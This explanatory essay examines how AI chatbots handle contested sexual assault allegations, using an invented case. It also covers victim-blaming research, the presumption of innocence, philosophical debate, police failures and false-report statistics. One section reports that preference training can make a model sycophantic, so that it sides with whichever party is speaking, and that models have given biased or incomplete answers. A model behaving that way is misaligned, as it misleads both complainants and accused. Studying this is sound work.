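# How AI systems should discuss contested allegations: avoiding victim-blaming and respecting the presumption of innocence

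## What is the conflict, and where do AI systems meet it?

People ask AI chatbots about contested allegations of rape, abuse, harassment and other wrongs. An allegation is contested if the person it names denies it or no competent body has ruled on it. People who support victims hold that a listener should not doubt or blame someone who reports an assault, while criminal courts presume the accused innocent until the prosecution proves guilt. A chatbot can violate either principle, and it usually has to answer after hearing from only one party.

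In an invented case, Ruth went back to her colleague Colin's flat after an office party. They had both been drinking, and they kissed. She says that she then told him to stop, that she froze, and that he had sex with her anyway. Two days later she types this into a chatbot and asks whether it was her fault and whether Colin is a rapist. The next day Colin tells the same chatbot that Ruth has complained to their employer and that the sex was consensual, and he asks for help preparing for a meeting with human resources. Lawyers would call Ruth the complainant, a term for someone who makes an allegation, whether or not it is true.

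### Victim-blaming and rape myths

Victim-blaming means assigning responsibility for a wrong to the person who suffered it. The statement "You shouldn't have gone to his flat" does this openly, and the question "Why did you go to his flat?" can do it by implication. Such remarks often reflect a rape myth, a false or unsupported belief about sexual violence that shifts blame or doubt to the victim, such as the belief that real victims report at once. Loughborough University's *How male rape myths stop some victims of sexual assault* describes another myth, that only strangers rape, and notes that most research on rape myths has left out male complainants.

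Psychologists measure belief in such myths with questionnaires. One part of the Illinois Rape Myth Acceptance Scale, headed "She Asked For It", includes the statements that a girl who goes to a room alone with a guy at a party is at fault if he rapes her, and that one who starts the kissing should not be surprised if he assumes she wants sex. Ruth's account matches both situations. She may well have kissed Colin, and an investigator may have good reason to ask about it. The myth is to infer from the kiss that she is to blame, or that she consented to everything that followed.

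Rinde, Vučić and colleagues (2024), in *She Asked for It?*, looked for these descriptions in real judgments. They screened 2,054 Norwegian appeal-court decisions from 2013 to 2023 and found 51 that described the victim in such terms based on a source other than the defendant. They paired each with a decision that had no such description but involved the same type of rape, with similar violence and evidence. The mean sentence was 25.3 months in decisions with the descriptions and 41.7 months in those without. Acquittals counted as zero months and were more common in decisions with the descriptions (eight against three), but excluding them still left a gap of about 15 months. Norwegian SciTech News' *Prejudice against victims can result in reduced rape sentences* (2025) reported the 16-month gap between the means, while the British Psychological Society's *Victim-blaming language results in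 shorter sexual assault sentences* (2025) reported the medians, 24 and 48 months, as averages.

The size of the effect is less certain than reported in the headlines. When Rinde and colleagues replaced the paired decisions with 51 random ones, the raw gap fell to about 8 months and could have been due to chance (p = 0.064). The gap was about 9 months after they adjusted for violence, medical evidence and the defendant's age. The design also can't fully separate a judge's prejudice from the facts of the case, since a judgment may mention a kiss because it was central to the dispute about consent.

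In some cases the prejudice appears in the court's reasoning. Rinde and colleagues recount one in which a Norwegian court acquitted a man of raping a colleague because she was a trained security guard, weighed 80 kilograms and should therefore have been able to stop him. Uppsala University's *Language in sexual offence judgments makes victims responsible* (2024) describes an analysis of 86 Swedish judgments in which the myths appeared mainly in the courts' own reasoning. Yet when researchers surveyed 243 Norwegian lay and professional judges about the myths, no statement got more than 11.1% agreement. Some judges may have hidden their views. Others may reject a myth when it is stated but still rely on it in deciding a case, and that habit would be hard to filter out of any text they write.

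Outside court, the harm comes from ordinary listeners. *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support* (Thoresen, Blix and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 173 women in Norway who had been sexually assaulted in the previous six months and had told someone. Most (85%) had heard that it was not their fault, but 32% had also heard, at least sometimes, that they had been irresponsible or not cautious enough. The reactions associated with more post-traumatic stress were a type the researchers call "unsupportive acknowledgment", which includes taking over the victim's decisions, telling her to get on with her life, and getting so angry at the perpetrator that she has to calm the listener down. A listener can therefore believe the victim and still respond badly. Because the women were surveyed only once, we cannot tell whether the reactions worsened the symptoms or the symptoms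 prompted the reactions.

### The presumption of innocence

The presumption of innocence is the legal rule that an accused person counts as innocent until the prosecution proves guilt. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 32, on the right to a fair trial, the prosecution carries the burden of proof, so the accused need not disprove the charge. It also gives the accused the benefit of any doubt and bars public authorities from announcing guilt before the verdict.

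In English law, the prosecution must prove the accused's state of mind as well as the act. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Key facts checklists* traces this rule to *Woolmington v DPP* (1935). Answering "Is he a rapist?" therefore requires knowing both what happened in the flat and what Colin knew or believed about Ruth's consent, and the chatbot has only Ruth's account of each.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only that the claim is more likely true than not. A judge who thought it 75% likely that Colin raped Ruth should find for her in a civil claim and acquit him in a criminal trial. These decisions are consistent because the standards differ, so an acquittal does not mean the court found that the complainant lied. The presumption of innocence governs how the state treats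 Colin, and a court can apply it fully without judging Ruth's honesty.

*Presumption of innocence*, a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, explains that the court has accepted official statements that voice suspicion in various situations, but that a statement that clearly indicates guilt breaches the presumption. Whether private speakers owe the accused the same restraint is a separate question.

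### Why supporters start from belief

Trauma-informed practice uses what is known about how people behave and remember after trauma to avoid harming them further. SAMHSA's *Trauma-Informed Approaches and Programs*, guidance from the US agency for mental health and substance use, lists safety, trust and the person's own choice among its principles. In Ruth's case, it means knowing that people may freeze during an assault and may wait a long time before telling anyone. Both reactions are common, so they don't count against her, though they don't prove her account either.

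The World Health Organization teaches health workers a first response with the acronym LIVES: listen, inquire about needs, validate, enhance safety, support. Safer Families summarizes "validate" as showing the person that you understand and believe them, and assuring them that they are not to blame. There are practical reasons to start by believing the person. Between 67% and 80% of victims tell someone, usually family or friends, according to research cited in *Will you be there for me?*, and some want only to process what happened. *Disclosure of Sexual Victimization* cites the argument that the first person told affects the victim's wellbeing more than everyone told later. If that person reacts with doubt, the victim may not talk about it again. If a nurse believes a false account, she mostly loses some time, and the care she offers does little harm to anyone.

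That last reason depends on a division of labour. The nurse's belief determines what care Ruth gets, and somebody else, starting with an open mind, decides what happens to Colin. Ruth's message asks a question for a nurse and then a question for a court, and the chatbot has nobody else to handle the second.

### Overcorrection and undercorrection

A model undercorrects when it leaves doubt or blame on the person reporting harm, sometimes in the name of neutrality. It might write to Ruth, "You had both been drinking, so he may have misread the signals you were giving." A model overcorrects when it treats an accusation as proved in order to avoid blaming a victim, as in "None of this is your fault; Colin is a rapist and belongs in prison."

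A neutral tone does not prevent the first failure. If a model tells Ruth that "there are two sides to every story", all the doubt falls on her, because she is the only person in the conversation. The same two errors are possible with Colin. A model undercorrects if it offers to collect stories about Ruth's drinking and past boyfriends to discredit her, and overcorrects if it refuses to explain a disciplinary hearing to him because it presumes he assaulted a colleague.

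Telling Ruth "It was not your fault" seems to presuppose an assault, and so to treat Colin as guilty. But much of what she needs to hear is true whatever he did that night. Drinking, going to someone's flat and kissing him do not make a person responsible for being raped. Her second question is harder, because answering yes or no would mean judging a man the chatbot has never heard from.

### How a model picks up both habits

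A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of human writing, much of it from the web, and it picks up the prejudices in that writing along with the grammar. *Algorithmic bias* (Wyer and Black, 2025) tested three successive versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the early 2020s, by giving them short openings such as "Women can" and "Men should not" and collecting 90,000 continuations. For the openings about women, sexualized violence was the most frequent topic. One continuation of "Why are women so" was "arrogant about being raped?" These models are long out of date and current ones rarely write so crudely, but developers still start by training models on human text.

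In a second stage people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Here it can acquire sycophancy, a tendency to agree with its user or tell them what they want to hear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which this happens. If the model agrees with the user in a share *p* of its answers before this stage, the share afterwards changes by

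*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

An answer with reward *r* has weight e^(β*r*), where β measures how hard the developer optimizes. The average weight is *m*₁ for agreeing answers, *m*₀ for other answers and *Z* for all answers. With light optimization, agreement grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than the rest. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it already leans firmly one way. Shapira and colleagues focused on false beliefs, but the formula holds for any behaviour that is either present or absent. A model could well be split on an unsettled allegation, so optimization may push it strongly towards agreeing with the user.

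On the whole, human raters favour agreement only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy more narrowly, as agreement where the context calls for correction or qualification, so acknowledging Ruth's distress would not count. In three large sets of human comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For contested claims about morals and personal relations, the margins were higher in every set, at 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points.

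AI judges, which developers also use to grade answers, can add to the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against such judges. It agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the judges were told to reward a group of values that includes supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. A developer who trains for warmth so that the model never blames Ruth could therefore be teaching it to treat Colin as guilty. When Colin talks to the chatbot the next day, the same habit works in his favour, and each of them may come away thinking that it took their side. Apart from sycophancy, gender also shifts a minority of models' verdicts on everyday quarrels in women's favour, as Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues found in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026).

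### Where the question comes up

Ruth and Colin are two of the cases. The others put different material in front of the model and carry different risks.

- A user reports harm. Survivors already meet chatbot answers when they look for help, and blame is only one thing that can go wrong. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested four models on survivors' questions about abuse through phones, accounts and other technology. In 81% of cases the answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% left out critical safety warnings.
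- A user is accused, and wants advice or a draft. For *The biased co-counsel*, researchers had ChatGPT-5 play a defence lawyer 90 times in a sexual assault case under Greek law, varying the accuser's gender identity. It often passed over the current consent-based statutes, which is poor service to the client as well as unfair to the accuser.
- A user asks about a public case, for instance whether a named actor "did it". The model may have far more to go on here than with Ruth, including court filings and press reports from both sides, but its answer may also reach many more people. The UN Human Rights Committee asks the media to avoid coverage that undermines the presumption of innocence.
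- A user asks how common false allegations are. That is a question about a base rate, how common something is in a whole group before anything is known about the individual case. The person asking may be a student writing an essay, or Colin's sister trying to decide whether to believe him.
- A user asks for a summary. A human resources officer pastes in Ruth's complaint and Colin's reply, and the model writes "the assault" where the complaint said "the alleged assault". Or a law student pastes in a judgment like the one about the security guard, and the summary repeats the court's reasoning as if it were a fact about the victim. Neither user asked the model for an opinion, so neither has much reason to check for one.

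## Must anyone other than a court presume innocence?

If Colin stood trial, the jury would have to acquit him unless the prosecution proved his guilt. Ruth's sister, Colin's manager and the chatbot have no power to convict anyone. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether people in their position owe Colin a similar presumption, and whether they owe it to Ruth to believe her.

### A rule for the state or a duty for everyone

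On the narrowest view, the presumption binds only the state when it tries to punish someone. In *#BelieveWomen and the Presumption of Innocence*, Ferzan (2021) concludes that the US Supreme Court's decisions require only that the prosecution prove a criminal charge beyond reasonable doubt. She argues that people in everyday life face two other questions: what they owe each other, and what to assume when the facts are in dispute. Someone who says "innocent until proven guilty" about an accused person in everyday conversation has assumed an answer to both.

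The narrow reading gives the presumption a definite content, so a court can enforce it without exception. The case for a wider reading is that people other than judges can also do serious harm to someone they think guilty. Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, weighs both readings and then describes several presumptions instead of a single one, each attached to a role. A trial court must treat the defendant as innocent until it has proof of guilt. A prosecutor must leave a suspect alone until the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction. Such evidence limits the presumption without defeating it. Ordinary citizens owe each other a modest trust. If a man stops a stranger to ask for directions and the stranger pulls out a weapon, the man has reason to feel insulted, because nothing he did justified the suspicion.

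Duff's civic presumption applies to people's actions but not their beliefs. Someone who thinks an acquaintance is guilty of a crime may end their friendship, avoid him at parties or stop doing business with him. Duff doesn't say that this is always right, only that it doesn't breach the presumption. Painting accusations on the man's house or shutting him out of public places would breach it. On this account, Ruth's friends can believe her and stop speaking to Colin, but they should not put up a notice about him in the office lobby.

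It's less clear how long suspicion may last. Duff accepts that suspects and defendants lose some of the trust that others enjoy, but he insists that these roles end with a verdict or a decision to drop the case. If Ruth tells only her friends and a chatbot, no official will ever end the suspicion. Duff's account partly resolves this problem, because no official has found a case for Colin to answer either. He therefore keeps his full standing in public dealings, however many people privately believe Ruth.

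### What "believe women" asks for

The slogan "believe women" responds to a wrong that Fricker (2007) analysed in *Testimonial Injustice*, a decade before the slogan spread. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a listener's prejudice leads him to give her less credibility than he otherwise would. In Fricker's example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects that Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father tells her that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. He means well and may not notice that he is using her sex to silence her. He misses the truth as a result, and wrongs Marge by treating her as someone who can't be a source of knowledge.

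Prejudice can also give a speaker too much credibility, which Fricker calls a credibility excess. Tilton (2024) points to the lynchings in the American South after the Civil War, which the killers justified with distorted claims that Black men had raped white women. A rule of simply believing women more would not have helped those men. The remedy has to be judging credibility accurately, which will sometimes mean believing a speaker more and sometimes less.

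Bolinger, in *#BelieveWomen and the Ethics of Belief*, reads the slogan in this spirit. She separates believing a speaker from believing what the speaker says. To believe a speaker is to treat her word as real evidence, so that it raises the listener's confidence by more than some minimum. If *p* is the claim, *C* the listener's confidence and *m* the minimum, the condition is

*C*(*p* | she says that *p*) − *C*(*p*) > *m*.

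Any further questions the listener asks must also be mainly about what happened, not about whether the speaker is lying. Bolinger thinks speakers are entitled to this much unless there is a specific reason to doubt them, and being a woman is not such a reason.

A listener can meet this condition and stay undecided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener is initially 50% confident that Ruth's account is true, and thinks she is ten times as likely to give it if it is true as if it is false. Hearing it raises the listener's confidence to 91%. If the listener thinks an innocent man is ten times as likely as a guilty one to deny the accusation, Colin's denial lowers that confidence back to 50%, and the listener has believed both speakers in Bolinger's sense. But guilty men have a strong reason to deny such accusations. If an innocent man is only 1.25 times as likely to do so, the listener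 ends at 89%. Another listener who gave both statements the same weight as this one but started at 5% would end at about 30%.

Ferzan denies that becoming more confident in someone's account counts as believing them. She thinks the law can treat women respectfully as witnesses but may not be able to offer them full belief. Her disagreement with Bolinger is partly about the word "believe", since both want listeners to give women's accounts proper weight and keep examining the evidence. The word still matters in conversation, because if a chatbot tells Ruth "I believe you" and means only that her account counts as evidence, she will almost certainly take it to mean more.

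*#MeToo & the role of Outright Belief* (2022) raises a more demanding objection. It argues that ordinary people owe victims certain responses, and that they can't respond properly while suspending judgement about whether the crime happened. Some responses do seem to need outright belief, such as being angry with Colin on Ruth's behalf or cutting him off, but many others don't. A listener can let Ruth talk, help her find a doctor and explain how to keep evidence without having decided what Colin did. The objection is most convincing for the people closest to Ruth, who will see Colin again and have to decide how to treat him.

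A listener might also claim to be fair by distrusting everyone equally on this subject, since nobody else was there to know what happened. Bolinger accepts that this may not be the prejudice Fricker described, but she replies that accused people nearly always have a reason to deny the charge. If listeners treat every denial as leaving the matter unresolved, they will in practice stop enforcing victims' rights whenever there is no other evidence.

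Bolinger also explains why a true statement about the presumption can hurt. The presumption is a starting point, before any evidence has come in. If Ruth describes what happened and the listener replies that Colin is innocent until proven guilty, the reply is only relevant if her account gives little reason to move from that starting point. So it implies that her word counts for very little. Speakers can cancel this implication. In Bolinger's example, a judge reminds jurors that a charge is not evidence of guilt, then tells them to weigh the evidence, including the complainant's. A chatbot could do much the same by telling Ruth that a tribunal would treat her account as evidence, then explaining what the tribunal would have to decide about Colin.

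Dorf on Law's *The Difference Between Presuming Innocence and Presuming Victim Perjury* (2018) draws a comparison with other crimes. When a man reports an armed robbery, police normally believe him and look for evidence that confirms or refutes his story. Nobody thinks this denies the suspect a fair trial.

### If the accusation is probably true

Gardiner goes further than Bolinger. In *The 'She Said, He Said' Paradox and the Proof Paradox*, she argues that a rape accusation is probably true even when the accused denies it and there is no other significant evidence about the event. Her reasons are that such accusations are rarely false, that people face serious consequences for making them, and that the accused has a reason to deny the charge whether or not it is true. A post from Cardiff University argues that even fair-minded people are wrong to reason that the two accounts cancel out.

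Gardiner herself notes a gap in the statistics, which is that not every accusation is denied. Accusations in general could therefore nearly always be true while denied ones are false more often. Suppose that 95 out of 100 accusations are true, and that all five innocent people but only ten of the guilty deny them. A third of the denied accusations would then be false. Real offenders surely deny more often than that, so the example doesn't refute her, but a figure for all accusations can't simply be applied to Colin.

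Another objection is that both people may be sincere. In an interview published by the University of Oxford (2026), Gardiner's interviewer suggested that some doubters don't suspect a lie, but wonder whether what happened is what they would call rape. Gardiner replied that victims do misclassify what happened to them, but mostly by not recognizing it as rape. She cited an early book on the subject in which roughly 73% of victims did not call their experience rape, although it counted as one. She thought the opposite mistake occurs but is very rare. Her reply supports taking Ruth's description seriously, but it doesn't settle what Colin understood at the time, and a criminal verdict may depend on that.

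Gardiner shows that if she is right about the probabilities, a puzzle follows in which each claim is plausible but they can't all be right. Her example is Title IX hearings, in which US colleges decide complaints of sexual misconduct. In 2011 the Obama administration told colleges to use the "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which most lawyers take to mean more likely than not. If the accusation is probably true whenever one student accuses and another denies, the accusation alone meets the standard. A finding of rape can justify expulsion. Yet it seems wrong to expel someone on one person's word against another's.

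Gardiner compares this with an older puzzle. A theatre manager knows that 200 of the 300 people in the audience got in without paying, and he sues one of them, Pam, chosen at random. It is 67% likely that she didn't pay, but hardly anyone thinks a court should hold her liable, because the manager would have the same figure if she had paid. Gardiner thinks that expelling a student because most accused people are guilty can similarly look like a form of profiling. She grants that the comparison is imperfect, because Ruth's accusation is specifically about Colin, and Ruth would probably not have made it if nothing had happened.

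Each way out of the puzzle has a drawback. Colleges could demand independent corroboration, but rape rarely has witnesses, so many true complaints would fail. They could raise the standard to "clear and convincing evidence", often put at 70% or 75%, which US rules allowed from August 2020. But the puzzle returns if accusations are reliable enough to meet that standard too. Colleges could also insist on ruling out a lie whenever the two parties contradict each other. Gardiner objects that under that rule, a man who blamed aliens for smashing a car would put the other party's honesty in doubt.

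The puzzle at least shows that an accusation can be probably true without the evidence being enough to punish someone, even under a standard that seems to equate the two. Gardiner imagines an investigator who has met neither student and has only heard their accounts second-hand. The accusation is still probably true on that evidence, but the investigator normally shouldn't expel anyone. A chatbot that has read two paragraphs from Ruth has even less evidence, because it hasn't been given the denial.

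Gardiner thinks that, outside institutions, people are far too slow to believe reports of rape. *Banal Skepticism and the Errors of Doubt* traces part of the problem to overly demanding standards for belief. In the Oxford interview, Gardiner recalled asking a student what he would think if someone accused a member of his fraternity. He said he would withhold judgement because the man could go to prison. She pointed out that he wasn't sending anyone to prison. He had imagined himself as a juror, but most people who talk about having been raped want support and don't name anyone.

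Her interviewer objected that widespread belief in an accusation can itself harm the accused, since colleagues can stop inviting them to conferences without any hearing. Gardiner answered that people overestimate this harm and that often not much happens, and she cited research suggesting that US students accused in college proceedings did not fare particularly badly. Her answer is little comfort to someone who does lose a job. She was more cautious about institutions, saying that testimony is easier to fake than video and that it would be strange if an employer could read a written accusation and a written denial and then fire the accused. Her defence of private belief therefore doesn't extend to a chatbot whose answer an employer might paste into a disciplinary file.

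### Two police failures

In 2014 Carl Beech, whom the press first called "Nick", told the Metropolitan Police in London that prominent public figures had sexually abused children and committed murder. According to The Independent's *The shortcomings of Operation Midland are now laid bare* (2019), a detective told the media at the start that officers believed Beech's claims were "credible and true". The police inspectorate, HMICFRS (2020), records that the force closed the investigation, Operation Midland, in March 2016, after serious problems with his credibility had emerged.

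The force had by then asked Sir Richard Henriques, a retired High Court judge, to review its conduct. He found 43 failings in Operation Midland, as The Justice Gap reported, including the "credible and true" statement. In passages quoted by The Secret Barrister (2019), a legal blog, Henriques concluded that an instruction to believe complainants had overridden the duty to investigate objectively. In July 2019 a jury convicted Beech of 12 counts of perverting the course of justice (Thompson, 2019, *MPS to publish full report into VIP sex abuse investigation*). The judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

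Officers had planned to test Beech's story. News Sniffer's *Carl Beech*, an archived press report, quotes their recorded decision to confirm, if asked, that they believed "Nick" (Beech), while noting that his evidence still needed testing. Henriques called this a serious mistake and could not see how any fully informed officer could have believed him. The case is awkward for Bolinger, who wants listeners to investigate the event before the speaker. She can reply that she makes an exception for specific reasons to doubt, and that police can look for traces of a murder without assuming that the witness is lying. Either way, once the force had publicly vouched for Beech, it could not express doubt about him without admitting that it had been wrong.

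Police in Lynnwood, Washington, made the opposite mistake in a case that ProPublica and The Marshall Project reconstructed in *An Unbelievable Story of Rape* (2015). In August 2008 an 18-year-old, whom they call Marie, reported that a stranger had broken into her flat, tied her up, raped her at knifepoint and photographed her. Someone close to Marie told the police she doubted the story, partly because of how Marie was behaving. Detectives confronted Marie with inconsistencies in her account, and she withdrew it under pressure. The city charged her with false reporting, and she accepted a deal that included probation, counselling and $500 in court costs. In 2011 detectives in Colorado arrested Marc O'Leary for a series of rapes and found his photographs of Marie. He had raped other women after her. Lynnwood later settled with Marie for $150,000.

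Marie had accused nobody by name, so the detectives' doubts protected no suspect. They treated only Marie as a suspect, and the presumption of innocence should have protected her once the city charged her with lying. Her demeanour and the gaps in her memory were weak evidence that she was lying, because people respond to trauma in many ways. Tuerkheimer (2017) argues in *Incredible Women* that US police doubt complainants by default. Bolinger quotes a survey from that article in which more than half of nearly 900 officers said that between 10% and 50% of sexual assault complainants lie.

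Both cases are relevant to the debate over "Start by Believing", a campaign that End Violence Against Women International, a US training organisation, launched in 2011. It asks friends and professionals, including police officers, to respond to a report of sexual assault with belief. In 2016 a commission advising Arizona's governor warned the state's criminal justice agencies against adopting it, because defence lawyers could use the slogan as evidence of a biased investigation. Supporters answer that belief is only the starting point and that the evidence still decides the outcome. That fairly describes how police treat a robbery victim, and the same approach might have protected Marie. However, the officers' note about "Nick" described much the same policy, and the people he accused were still harmed.

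Critics also worry about what happens when a believed account turns out to be false. Skeptic quotes the Harvard law professor Jeannie Suk Gersen, who argues that if a movement rests on the belief that accusers never lie, a single liar calls the whole movement into question. A case like Beech's would discredit an assurance that the allegation is true, but not a promise to listen and investigate. After Beech's conviction, The Independent said in an editorial that he had made it harder for real victims to be heard.

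### What English judges tell juries

Courts used to encourage juries to distrust women who alleged sexual offences. Verdict (2018) describes how US judges cautioned jurors about lying rape complainants and often required corroboration that they didn't require for other witnesses. English judges also had to warn juries in sexual cases that it was dangerous to convict on a complainant's word alone, until Parliament abolished the requirement in 1994.

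English judges now often give a different warning. The Crown Court Compendium, the handbook they use to draft their directions, contains examples that tell jurors not to assume there is a typical rape, rapist or victim. If Ruth had waited a month before telling anyone, the judge could explain that a late complaint is not necessarily false, nor an immediate one necessarily true. The judge must not suggest which side to believe. The jury still decides what the delay means in this case, and must acquit unless the prosecution has made it sure of guilt.

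Such a direction may well lead to more convictions, because it takes away arguments that used to win acquittals. But the presumption of innocence entitles Colin to make the prosecution prove its case, not to have a jury that holds false beliefs about women who drink. The judge has removed a bad reason for doubting Ruth but hasn't given the jury a reason to believe her. Colin can still argue that her account changed in an important detail, or that a message she sent that night contradicts it.

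The two aims are compatible in a courtroom, and a chatbot can copy the method by correcting a myth while leaving the facts open. But unlike a chatbot, a jury has heard both people questioned, has to decide only whether the prosecution proved the charge, and never has to comfort Ruth. The directions don't cover what to say to her two days after the party.

### Different duties for different roles

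Much of this disagreement shrinks once the duties are attached to roles, as Duff attaches his presumptions. People around Ruth and Colin can owe them different things without anyone being inconsistent:

- A friend may take sides. Bolinger leaves open that friends have a duty to believe the best of each other, or that partners should accept each other's word when the evidence points the other way. Colin's friends could owe him the same.
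- A counsellor works with what Ruth feels and needs, and seldom has to decide what Colin did.
- An investigator has to take Ruth's account seriously enough to look for evidence, and has to look just as hard for evidence that would clear Colin.
- A reporter tells people who can't check the facts for themselves, and so must keep what someone alleges apart from what anyone has established.
- A judge or juror hears both sides, applies the standard of proof and acquits if the evidence falls short.

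The roles work because different people fill them and can step aside when their roles conflict. Ruth's counsellor would not also advise Colin. If his manager is also his closest friend, the company can ask somebody else to run the inquiry. But the separation is never perfect, since a friend who believes Ruth may also sit on the committee that decides Colin's promotion.

A chatbot can fill all five roles within a day, some of them for both Ruth and Colin. It usually doesn't know that they are talking about the same night, so it can't recognize the conflict of interest and withdraw.

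The chatbot can combine some of these duties more easily than others. It can listen to both Ruth and Colin, explain procedures to them and help each find support without wronging the other. It can also help an investigator sort the evidence. But it can't give both Ruth and Colin a friend's loyalty, because that would mean taking Ruth's word against Colin's. It can't act as a judge either, because it has no way to test what either of them says.

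Users can also assign a role themselves. Ruth might write, "Answer as my best friend: is he a rapist?" A human friend who said yes would be drawing on years of knowing her, and might lose Colin's friendship over it. The chatbot would have only two paragraphs to go on, and would probably give the same answer to anyone else who typed them.

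## How often are allegations false, and how should an AI answer that question?

Gardiner's claim that a denied accusation is probably true depends on false accusations being rare. The usual estimate is that 2% to 10% of sexual assault reports to police are false. Researchers counted the reports that someone had shown to be false, so the estimate leaves out any false report that nobody exposed.

### Who decides that a report is false

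In most studies, a police officer first decides how to classify a report. Under FBI guidance, US police may clear a report as "unfounded" if their investigation shows it to be false or baseless. A baseless report can be truthful. *False Allegations of Sexual Assault* (Lisak, Gardinier and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a woman who says she was raped while drunk and honestly adds that she can't clearly recall whether there was penetration. Police may decide that her account doesn't meet the legal definition of rape. In 1997 US police classified 8% of rape reports as unfounded, and people often cite that number as the rate of false reports.

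The International Association of Chiefs of Police says police can call a sexual assault report false only if a thorough investigation finds evidence that no crime took place. Failing to prove an assault isn't enough, and neither is a late report or a complainant who stops cooperating. *Unfounding Sexual Assault* notes that many researchers gave no clear definition of a false allegation or used one that conflicts with these rules.

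Police also often ignore the rules for classifying reports. According to research cited in *#StudentsToo*, officers were most likely to classify a report as false or unfounded if the complainant had been drinking, knew the suspect, was unsure of details, seemed unemotional or refused to cooperate, but cases with strong evidence had the same features. Canadian police classified 19% of sexual assault allegations as unfounded in 2016 and 14% in 2017, according to Statistics Canada figures quoted in Wikipedia's *False accusation of rape*. Most of the drop probably reflects a change in how police recorded cases, since complainants' honesty is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

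### One study as a table

Lisak and colleagues studied all 136 sexual assaults reported to the police department of a large university in the north-eastern United States from 1998 to 2007. A senior investigator wrote an anonymous summary of each case, and two pairs of researchers classified the summaries independently. They then questioned two investigators who had brought the full files, and agreed on final classifications. The pairs had disagreed on only seven cases, and neither pair had classified any of those seven as false.

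| Category | What it covers | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | A thorough investigation found evidence that the assault did not happen | 8 | 5.9% |
| Proceeded | Police referred the case for prosecution or discipline, or the university took other action | 48 | 35.3% |
| Did not proceed | Evidence was insufficient, the complainant withdrew or could not identify the attacker, or a truthful account did not describe a sexual assault in law | 61 | 44.9% |
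| Too little information | The file lacked basic facts, such as who was involved | 19 | 14.0% |

In three of the eight false reports, the complainant clearly admitted making the story up. A fourth complainant partly admitted it, and other evidence supported her admission. In three more, police established the fabrication through interviews and fact-checking, although the complainant never said her report was false. The last complainant recanted, but the facts suggested she had mislabelled the incident as much as invented it.

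The 5.9% figure doesn't show that the other 94.1% of the reports were true, because a referral is not a finding of guilt and 80 of the 136 reports (59%) ended with no finding. If all 80 were true, along with the 48 that proceeded, the false share would be 5.9%. If all 80 were false, it would be 64.7%. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the 80. If one in ten of them was false, the total would be 11.8%, and if one in five was, it would be 17.6%. It would be just as wrong to count only the 35% that proceeded as credible and treat the rest as doubtful, since police drop many true reports for lack of evidence.

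Even the 5.9% is not a strict minimum, because police can classify a true report as false. Lynnwood police did this to Marie, the 18-year-old whose rapist had photographed her. A count of false reports from the city's files before 2011 would have included hers.

### What the other studies found

Lisak and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies. In several of them, researchers checked the police classifications against other records or stricter rules, and the share of reports classified as false fell sharply.

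| Study | Reports | Police classification | False after the researchers' check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, 1970 | 116 | 64% unfounded | 10.3% |
| Philadelphia, 1972–75 | 709 | 15% unfounded | 3% |
| England and Wales, 1985 | 302 | 24% "no crime" | 8.3% |
| UK Home Office, published 2005 | 2,643 | 8.2% false | 2.5% |

In the 2005 study, police labelled some reports false because the complainant was mentally ill, had been drinking or had given inconsistent statements. Their own rules required a credible admission or strong evidence that a report was false, and only 67 of the 216 reports they labelled false met that test. In Toronto, five of the 12 false reports came from someone other than the alleged victim, such as a relative or boyfriend.

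Other researchers relied more on the police. In the Australian state of Victoria, police doubted 77 of 812 reports (9.5%) but classified only 17 (2.1%) as false, and in each of those they charged the complainant or threatened to. Police in eight US communities, who had been trained to use common definitions, classified 6.8% of 2,059 reports as false. NSVRC's *False Reporting*, an overview from a US resource centre on sexual violence, gives 7.1% for the same project.

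The highest and lowest figures have weaker evidence behind them. In a 1994 study, the sociologist Eugene Kanin classified 41% of 109 reports in a small Midwestern city as false. He counted a report as false if the complainant admitted that it was. The city's police offered every complainant a lie-detector test. Lisak and colleagues object that this intimidates already hesitant complainants into giving up, and Marie's case shows that someone who reported truthfully can retract under pressure. At the low end, the well-known 2% figure for New York comes from a 1975 book by Susan Brownmiller, and its only traceable source is a judge's remark at a bar association meeting.

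Ferguson and Malouff (2016), in *Assessing Police Classifications of Sexual Assault Reports*, combined seven studies and estimated that 5.2% of reports were confirmed false, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.9%. The rates varied between studies, and differences in country, year and two features of the method did not explain the variation. The interval covers only the uncertainty about confirmed false reports, not unsettled cases. Ferguson and Malouff say the total rate of false reports would be higher if it included those cases.

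Many people who cite the 5% leave that out. In *A false consensus*, a submission to Australia's law reform commission, Papadimitriou and Nankivell (2024) argue that such figures are at best a lower bound. In an earlier review, they recalculated the 2005 Home Office figure of 2.5%, using what they considered modest assumptions about withdrawn complaints, acquittals and cases with too little evidence. The figure rose to more than 10% and could approach 15%, as the criminologist Ros Burnett reports in The Justice Gap's *Just how rare are false allegations of sexual assault?*. The higher figures depend on those assumptions, since nobody established which of the extra cases were false. In the same review, Papadimitriou and Nankivell found no credible evidence that women routinely invent assaults, and accepted that most reports are true.

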